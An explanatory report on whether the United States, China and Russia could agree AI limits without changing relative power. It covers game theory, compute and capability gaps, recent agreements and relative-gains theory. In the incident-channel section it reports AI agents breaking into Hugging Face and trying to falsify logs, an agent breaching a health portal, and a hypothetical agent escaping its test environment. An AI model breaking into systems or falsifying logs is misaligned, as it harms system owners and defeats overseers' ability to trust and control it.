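# Could the United States, China and Russia agree on AI limits without changing their relative power?

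## The bargaining problem and where the three powers start

An AI limit is any agreed restriction on developing or using artificial intelligence. The United States, China and Russia have reasons to want one because they face some of the same dangers, such as a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon, an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's network, or a system that its makers cannot control. They also have a reason to refuse, because an agreement that makes all three safer can still weaken one relative to the others, and great powers pay close attention to their relative power.

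### Why states that fear the same outcome still race

Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or advance their AI development. Each pair of numbers below ranks one of the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), first for A and then for B.

| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3) to a race (2), but each would most like to advance alone (4). If A expects B to hold back, A does better by advancing (4) than by holding back too (3). If A expects B to advance, A still does better by advancing (2) than by holding back (1). B reasons the same way, so they race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises here without either side misreading the other or wishing it harm.

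The two states have no one to enforce their promises to each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that, without an international sovereign, a policy that benefits everyone when others cooperate may bring disaster when they do not. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being cheated does less harm, when cheating gains less, when mutual restraint is worth more or a race does more harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Most changes a negotiator can make to an AI limit affect one of these conditions. Inspections that catch cheating early, for instance, reduce both the victim's loss and the cheater's gain.

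The ranking in the table is a contestable assumption. If leaders came to think that racing ahead alone to very powerful AI would endanger the winner too, they would rank mutual restraint first. The game would then be the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all help to trap the stag. In that game, each player restrains itself unless it doubts that the other will do the same. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) objected that both games are usually inadequate models of how states behave without a common authority. The objection carries weight for AI because each player in the table moves once, whereas governments move many times, watch each other, and can resume a training programme when a rival cheats. The table shows why a promise alone is worth little, but it does not show that agreement is impossible.

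Jervis calls the wider problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits him with explaining how states whose basic aims are compatible can end up in competition and even at war. An AI system that Washington builds to defend its networks may look to Beijing like preparation for an attack, and a Chinese defensive system may look the same to Washington.

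Rivals can still make deals. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less expensive to prepare for. Arms control in this sense requires only a shared interest in avoiding something, not trust, friendship or disarmament.

A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival. If a limit is worth 4 units of security to the United States and 10 to China, both gain in absolute terms, but the United States has a relative loss of 6. A government that cares only about its absolute gain would sign, but one that expects its rival to use that difference against it may not.

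### Rules of conduct and capability limits

Some AI limits are rules of conduct, which bar a use or require a notice without changing any state's AI capability. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to establish in September 2026 would be one, once it has terms, and neither government would give up any chips. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

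A capability limit restricts chips, training runs, research or what models can do. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) uses a typical design, in which the parties cap the compute anyone may use to train a model and raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Compute means the chips, data centres and power behind AI. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would still improve models under such a cap.

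The same ceiling on training compute can constrain two states very differently. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that China's Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Qwen3-Max, released that September. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative. If they are right, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have prohibited xAI's training run but allowed Alibaba to use more than six times as much compute as it did.

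### What it means to keep relative positions unchanged

Negotiators could take "without shifting relative positions" to mean preserving either today's balance of power or the balance each side expects if there is no agreement. The two readings coincide only if everyone expects the present balance to last.

Suppose the United States leads by seven months today. Let *L* be the U.S. lead in two years' time under an agreement, *U* the lead Washington expects by then without one, and *C* the lead Beijing expects without one. Washington expects to lose no ground if *L* is at least *U*, and Beijing expects to lose none if *L* is at most *C*. Both conditions can hold only if *U* is no greater than *C*. Now suppose Washington expects a lead of ten months and Beijing expects three. A freeze at seven would preserve today's balance, but Washington would see it as a loss of three months and Beijing as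 a loss of four. Any other lead would be worse for one of them. Because both sides are optimistic about the race, they cannot agree on a lead unless the absolute gains from an agreement outweigh the ground each thinks it is giving up.

Shared expectations also create a problem. If both governments expect the American lead to widen from seven months to ten, a freeze at seven would leave China three months better off than expected and the United States three months worse off. A deal that let the lead widen as expected would require Beijing to agree to fall further behind.

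Whether an agreement preserves relative power also depends on how power is measured. If one state has 70 units of compute and another has 10, an agreement that lets each add 10 more keeps the gap at 60 units but reduces the ratio from seven to one to four to one. The stronger state could argue that it had lost ground, while the weaker state could argue that the gap had not changed.

### The American lead over China

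Estimates of the lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, range from a few weeks to about nine months. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index and identifies when each country reached a given level. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. AISI, its British counterpart, tested the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that China's GLM-5.2 was the best. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), used Arena, a leaderboard that scores models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware collected newer estimates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

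| Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models on its index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | The same model on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Next Web | Top Arena scores, March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
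| Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, citing Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months; perhaps up to 9 with newer models |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition in CAISI's set, but 44% and 78% respectively on an unpublished software task. A test on which both models score near 100% cannot show a gap, and models may do better on public tests than on ones their developers have never seen. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which is a reason to prefer its figure to DeepSeek's, though CAISI is not neutral either.

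The Arena percentage is the weakest number in the table, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero and a gap expressed as a percentage of them means very little. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quoted Stanford's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed". On the standard formula for such ratings, the 39-point gap means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. That is a narrow margin in user preference, and it cannot be converted into a lead in months.

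Analysts also measure the time gap between Chinese and American models in different ways. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that one can match a Chinese model to the next American model above its level, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trend lines through both countries' models. These methods give different answers, especially just after a big release. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the newest frontier systems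 at hacking.

The best single estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models in late 2026 is probably six to eight months, with an error of a few months either way. Nobody outside the laboratories can date the models they have not released.

### Compute and the chip supply chain

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The two counts use different methods, so they do not show that China's share has fallen.

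China's figure is the less certain of the two. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is thin and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the rest of Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese compute is right, China's total could be anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million. Epoch AI leaves out the compute that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which the US government had begun to restrict more tightly by November 2026.

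National chip totals are also a poor proxy for frontier training. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so a seven-to-one ratio in chips need not mean the same ratio in compute for frontier training. This may partly explain why the models are only months apart despite such a large gap in hardware.

Both countries depend on foreign factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so a war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt American AI as well. Epoch AI estimates from its modelling that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. It also estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the upper end of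 the uncertainty range. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 relied on processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and the stockpile of these parts is running out.

These dependencies shape what each side can expect without an agreement. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, China's own production has almost no chance of closing the gap, but American policy could close much of it. Exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as domestic weak points in the American lead. American officials therefore have some reason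 to expect the lead to grow, and Chinese officials have some reason to expect it to shrink. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks.

### Russia

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in the database that Dror Poleg charted in August 2026, so Russia's share is very small at most. The database covers notable models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate, so secret military systems would not appear in it. The estimates of the lead in months cover only American and Chinese models.

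Russia is stronger in nuclear weapons than in AI. Independent estimates give it more than 4,000 warheads in its military stockpile, somewhat more than the United States and several times as many as China. These estimates have become harder to check since Moscow stopped exchanging treaty data with Washington in 2023. Because Russia's power rests partly on this arsenal, an AI limit could weaken Russia without changing its share of compute, if the limit left a rival free to build AI that finds missile submarines or helps to intercept warheads.

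## What the three powers have agreed so far

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China reached several understandings about AI. None of them clearly requires either government to give up any AI capability, and Russia is not a party to any of them. The only document the three presidents have issued together, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, does not mention AI.

| Date | Content | Form | Means of checking | Cost in AI capability |
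|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by Biden and Xi | None announced | None |
| May 2026 | The two governments will start talks on AI | Announcement after the Beijing summit | Whether they meet | None |
| September 2026 | A US–China dialogue on AI, with a round in November | Separate statement by each government | Whether they meet | None |
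| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Separate statement by each government | None announced | None, but some loss of secrecy |
| 19 November 2026 | UN reform, petroleum, the International Criminal Court, nuclear risk | Declaration by all three presidents | None | None |
| 20 November 2026 | Humans stay involved in major military actions | Spoken account by the US Treasury Secretary | None announced | None, or some military speed |
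| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Spoken account by Trump | None announced | Unknown, since there are no terms |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes this as an agreement that the two presidents signed. In its summary of the meeting, the White House said only that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control. That affirmation is a shared opinion about what should happen, and it neither defines "human control" nor gives either government a way to inspect the other's chain of command.

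The agreement also required very little. The United States had already adopted the same rule as policy in 2022, so Biden promised nothing new. A state that means to keep a human in charge anyway loses nothing by saying so, and it is somewhat safer if its rival does the same. Such a limit affects relative power about as little as any AI limit could.

Six months earlier, officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI, but the meeting went badly because the delegations were mismatched. Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to Chinese officials treating the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like the old climate talks,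 while American officials treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

A government that values a dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations has a reason to suspend it when relations worsen. China, for example, met American officials to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

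### The dialogue and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records. According to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks because they already met often. The analysis predicted that this would pull the talks towards export controls.

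*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first official US–China talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term were due in mid-September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two teams had discussed AI during a round of trade consultations.

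Xi then visited Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and they match closely. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish a bilateral channel for incidents.

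The passages differ in two places. The American text says the next exchange will happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese text says "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the first. The American text also refers throughout to "SI", short for "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The wording has no practical effect while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter a great deal in a binding text. "Super intelligence" usually means systems far more capable than people, so a party could argue that a rule about SI did not cover its current models.

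Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's agenda in a speech in early November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. Comparing methods might share a little know-how, but it would not reduce either country's capabilities.

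The incident channel has a clearer purpose. In summer 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other today.

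But neither government has published rules for the channel. Berkowitz found no indication of which incidents would trigger its use or what each side would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson, also speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said she thinks anything affecting nuclear command should reach both presidents quickly.

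The channel also lacks a reliable supply of information. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an article by 李 and 赫德林 on what the channel needs to work, points out that no US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Two bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no duty or deadline to notify a regulator. An American official acting in good faith could therefore have nothing to report because the company had not disclosed the incident.

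A state that uses such a channel gives up some secrecy. For example, if it honestly reports that an agent escaped its test environment and broke into a hospital network, its rival also learns what the agent can do. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

It is unclear whether either promise had been kept by the end of November. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments could count that as the November exchange, but there is no public confirmation that officials held a separate round of the dialogue. In early November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, and the leaders went to Shenzhen to bring it closer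 to completion. In their reported remarks on 20 November about what the trip had achieved, neither Trump nor Bessent announced that the channel had opened, so a negotiator should assume that it does not work yet.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of what they issued, which runs to a preamble and four points:

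1. The three countries committed to reform the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges.
2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. The three leaders agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

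None of the points requires any of the three powers to reduce or cap anything. The declaration has no deadlines, inspection terms or complaints procedure. The Arms Control Association also found no steps in it towards limiting nuclear arsenals.

The history of the sentence about nuclear war shows that such wording predicts little about what governments do next. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France affirmed it again in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, the United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia.

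As soon as the two sides in Shenzhen discussed actual capability, they discussed who would cut and by how much. Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese replied by asking whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. He called that "a hard thing". Beijing has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement before the meeting. That might signal some flexibility, or it might only reflect a short statement.

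For someone drafting an AI limit, the useful part of the declaration is the nuclear dialogue in point 4. It is the only planned forum in this record that would include all three powers, and AI in nuclear command fits under "nuclear risks". Russia could join the Biden–Xi statement there, which would create a three-power AI limit with almost no loss of capability for any of them. The declaration neither commits the three countries to discussing this nor prevents them from doing so.

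### Humans in major military actions

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a broader rule about AI and the military, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. China's Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a general appeal about AI and contains no rule for armed forces.

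There is no text, so the only evidence of the terms is Bessent's wording, which changed during a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then added in the same sentence that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

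These versions would permit different things. For example, a warship's missile defences may fire automatically at incoming missiles because a human would take too long to react. The first version would require human involvement in each shot, while the last would let the ship fire freely as long as a human launched the operation. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since the word covers both a commander who approves a whole campaign in the morning and an officer who checks every target.

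Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the missing definitions matter because China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Unless a rule specifies which decisions humans must make, Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations, even though a human would still approve everything.

Bessent insisted that the rule has "nothing to do with competition". He is right about the narrow version. Both militaries can still build whatever systems they like, and it is hard to imagine either launching a major operation without a human decision. But the broad version would slow both sides in situations where speed decides the outcome, and the side that had gained more speed from automation would lose more. The understanding passes as a rule of conduct that doesn't affect relative power mainly because it is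 vague. A version precise enough to matter would probably disadvantage one side more than the other.

### What the two leaders have said about limits

At the APEC summit on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. The next day, he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

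The two statements conflict less than they seem to. "Globalist regulation" suggests rules made by international bodies, not a bargain between two presidents. Trump also ruled out "anything to control or stifle" AI, which leaves room for a rule of conduct but very little for a cap on American models. This reading fits Bessent's interview, in which he praised the agreement on human involvement and argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

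Xi has been more consistent in public. He urged safeguards in Washington in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, and again in Shenzhen. His government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Yet in his reported remarks, he does not offer to cap Chinese training runs or slow Chinese laboratories. Calls for human control also suit the country that is behind, since they require no concession from it and put pressure on the more reluctant leader.

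Both leaders therefore want some rules, and so far both have asked only for rules that leave their own programmes intact.

### How to tell a commitment from a statement of intent

Diplomatic texts mix promises with hopes. Under international law, a text is binding if the states intended to be bound by it, whatever its title. A drafter can usually judge the practical weight of a sentence by asking what a government would have to do to break it.

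A government can break a promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" only by refusing to talk, and it cannot break a statement that it "reaffirmed" something, because that reports a belief. The closest thing to a real commitment in the AI record is the sentence in the Chinese text that sets the next exchange for November 2026, since it names an act and a month. That commitment is only to hold a meeting, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments kept it.

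Matching texts are another sign of agreement. When each side publishes its own version, as both did in September, each can later defend its own wording. A spoken account by one side's minister is even weaker evidence, because the other side can deny it without contradicting anything it has published.

Readers can also judge a promise by whether there are officials to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if presidents endorse a dialogue but lack agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, they will get "a channel rather than a process". A government that assigns staff, passes a reporting law or issues orders to its armed forces has begun to act on its promise.

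The rule on human involvement is a statement of intent that humans should be involved in major military actions. To make it a commitment, two parties might agree that from 1 March 2027 neither will strike the other's territory or forces unless an officer has approved each target. Each would give the other a copy of the military order putting this into effect, and the two would meet within 48 hours if either alleged a breach. Compliance could still be hard to verify, but each side would know what it had promised and would have a document to point to if the other broke the agreement.

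### A foundation or a ceiling

The hopeful view is that small agreements lead to larger ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest result in November could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Early agreements could plausibly help with a later capability limit, which would need much of the same company reporting and technical staff as the incident channel.

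Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suspects that the September results were close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue can help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks but makes him less likely to accept a freeze. Werbach adds that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are also valuable to armies and intelligence services. He doubts that either country will give up these abilities.

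So far the record fits McGuire's view better. Since 2024 the understandings have expanded from nuclear weapons to military action in general, but they have not become more demanding, and the latest ones have no written terms. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, despite the new talks.

This evidence is weak, though, because governments building towards capability limits would probably also start with steps that required no sacrifice. Two years of such steps are therefore roughly what we would expect under either view. A step that did require a sacrifice would be more informative. For example, Congress could require companies to report incidents so that there was information to share through the channel, or Beijing could disclose an embarrassing accident at a Chinese laboratory before anyone else found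 out. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and written terms for the guardrails or the channel would be a modest sign that McGuire had underestimated what the governments could agree on.

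## Judging how much relative gains will matter

Washington and Beijing could easily endorse human control of nuclear weapons because neither gave up more than the other. A cap on chips or training runs would almost certainly hurt one of them more, and the chances of agreement would depend on how much that state minded. Political scientists debated this problem in the 1980s and early 1990s. They produced a simple formula for how much inequality a state will tolerate and identified some conditions that make it tolerate more.

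### The claim that states refuse deals that favour rivals

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz wrote that when two insecure states could both gain from cooperating, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. States have no government above them to call on, so in Waltz's view even states that aren't greedy must plan for what a rival could do with extra strength, whatever it intends today. The Open University applies the idea to the United States and China, which might give up gains from trade because one fears that trade would improve the other's security position.

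Joseph Grieco used this point to criticize a more hopeful school in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Its best-known member, Robert Keohane, agreed that no authority stands over states but thought that realists such as Waltz drew too bleak a conclusion. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane treated cheating as a main obstacle to cooperation. He argued that international institutions could help states watch one another, and that a state would be less likely to cheat partners it expected to deal with for years. Grieco replied that a state may reject a deal even when it is sure its rival will comply, because the rival can still gain more from the deal.

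Better inspections would reassure a government that fears cheating, but not one that expects to lose ground even if everyone obeys the rules. A simple repeated game cannot settle which fear matters more. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that such a game illustrates how cooperation can be beneficial in the long run but gives no grounds for dismissing a concern with relative gains.

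### A formula for how much inequality a state will accept

Grieco expressed his claim as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. U is the deal's overall value to the state, which accepts if U is zero or more. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain. At k = 1, the state subtracts one unit from its own gain for every unit more that its rival gains.

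Suppose an AI limit is worth 6 units of security to the United States and 10 to China. Washington's U is then 6 − 4k, so it accepts only if k is at most 1.5. If the negotiators move one unit from China to the United States, U becomes 7 − 2k and Washington accepts at any k up to 3.5. If they split the gains equally, k makes no difference because there is no gap.

| US gain (V) | Chinese gain (W) | Washington accepts if |
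|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | k is at most 1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | k is at most 3 |
| 7 | 9 | k is at most 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | k has any value |

Small transfers have a large effect here, because each unit moved raises the smaller gain by one and narrows the gap by two. The transfer could be a change in the limit or a concession on another issue, such as lower tariffs. China would accept every deal in the table, since it never gains less than the United States.

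The second row gives Washington nothing extra and removes two units of China's gain, yet if k = 2, Washington would accept it after refusing the first. Governments that are very sensitive to relative gains can therefore prefer a worse agreement.

Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if it expects its partner to gain more, but his formula lets a state accept some of these deals. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed this with a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. If k, the first state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout treated this as a flaw in the formula. For a negotiator it is more of a reason to drop Grieco's flat claim, because a state that cares about gaps only to some degree may still accept a deal that gives its partner more.

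Lieshout also criticized Grieco for ignoring what happens if there is no deal. A state might hate to see an ally gain far more than itself and still sign, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. V and W should therefore be measured against what would happen without an agreement, not against today's position. Suppose the 6 and 10 in the first row are gains from today's position, but without an agreement China would gain 3 and the United States nothing. Measured against that outcome, the deal gives the United States 6 and China 7, and Washington should accept at any k up to 6.

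Nobody can look up a government's k. Grieco expected it to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, and higher in security than in economics. He also expected it to be higher when a state's power is declining, or when a state can easily turn its gains into power elsewhere. He thought it was always above zero, even between allies. *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains* points out that the original debate never formalised k, and proposes that it should depend on a state's power compared with its partner's and with the rest of the system. The numbers in these examples illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

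### How the number of states changes the result

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when more than two are involved.

A simplified case, in which a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, shows why. In a world of two states, the deal worth 6 to it and 10 to its rival scores −4, so it refuses. If there is also a third state that stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the average gain of the others falls to 5, and the same deal scores +1. With eleven states, nine of them outside the deal, it would score +5. The score rises because the state still falls behind its rival, but both gain on every state outside the deal.

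In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on them. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that states worry about percentage gains and that new states usually appear because an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under Mosher's assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

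The disagreement matters less for AI because Russia is too far behind to count as a third competitor of similar weight. If Washington gave China nine-tenths of the weight in its comparison and Russia one-tenth, the 6 and 10 deal would score 6 − 9, or −3, only one point higher than without Russia. An AI limit between Washington and Beijing is therefore close to the two-state case, where Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains do the most harm.

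### Why it matters whether a state can use its advantage

Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, even though each values only its own welfare. The states first choose whether to cooperate economically, and one that has pulled ahead can later attack. If the leader would gain more from attacking than it would lose in the fighting, the other state expects to lose later what it gains now, and cooperation collapses. If attacking would leave the leader worse off, it cannot use its advantage and the other state can ignore the gap.

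Powell's result lets a drafter treat k as the state's expected loss from each unit of gap. Suppose each unit raises the chance that the rival will one day coerce the state by one percentage point, and that the state would lose 50 units if coerced. The expected loss is then half a unit per unit of gap, so k is 0.5 and the state accepts the 6 and 10 deal. If it would lose 400 units, k is 4 and it refuses even the 7 and 9 deal. A government can therefore have a low k in one field and a high k in another, even if its preferences are the same in both.

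Grieco called this model constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) adds a reason the problem can grow. In his model, states that are unsure of each other's territorial ambitions arm to deter attack, but the cost of arming makes the status quo worth less to them. That makes each state more dangerous to the other, which then has to arm more. If governments came to treat AI spending as arming, a long race could make them harder to reassure than when it began.

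### How states and citizens have behaved

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his theory on allies by studying how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes on non-tariff barriers from the Tokyo Round, the world trade negotiations that ended in 1979. Cooperation went better on customs valuation than on government procurement or technical standards. Keohane's account does little to explain this difference, because the same two partners dealt with each other under every code and expected to go on doing so for decades. Grieco attributed the failures to European fears that the Americans would gain more.

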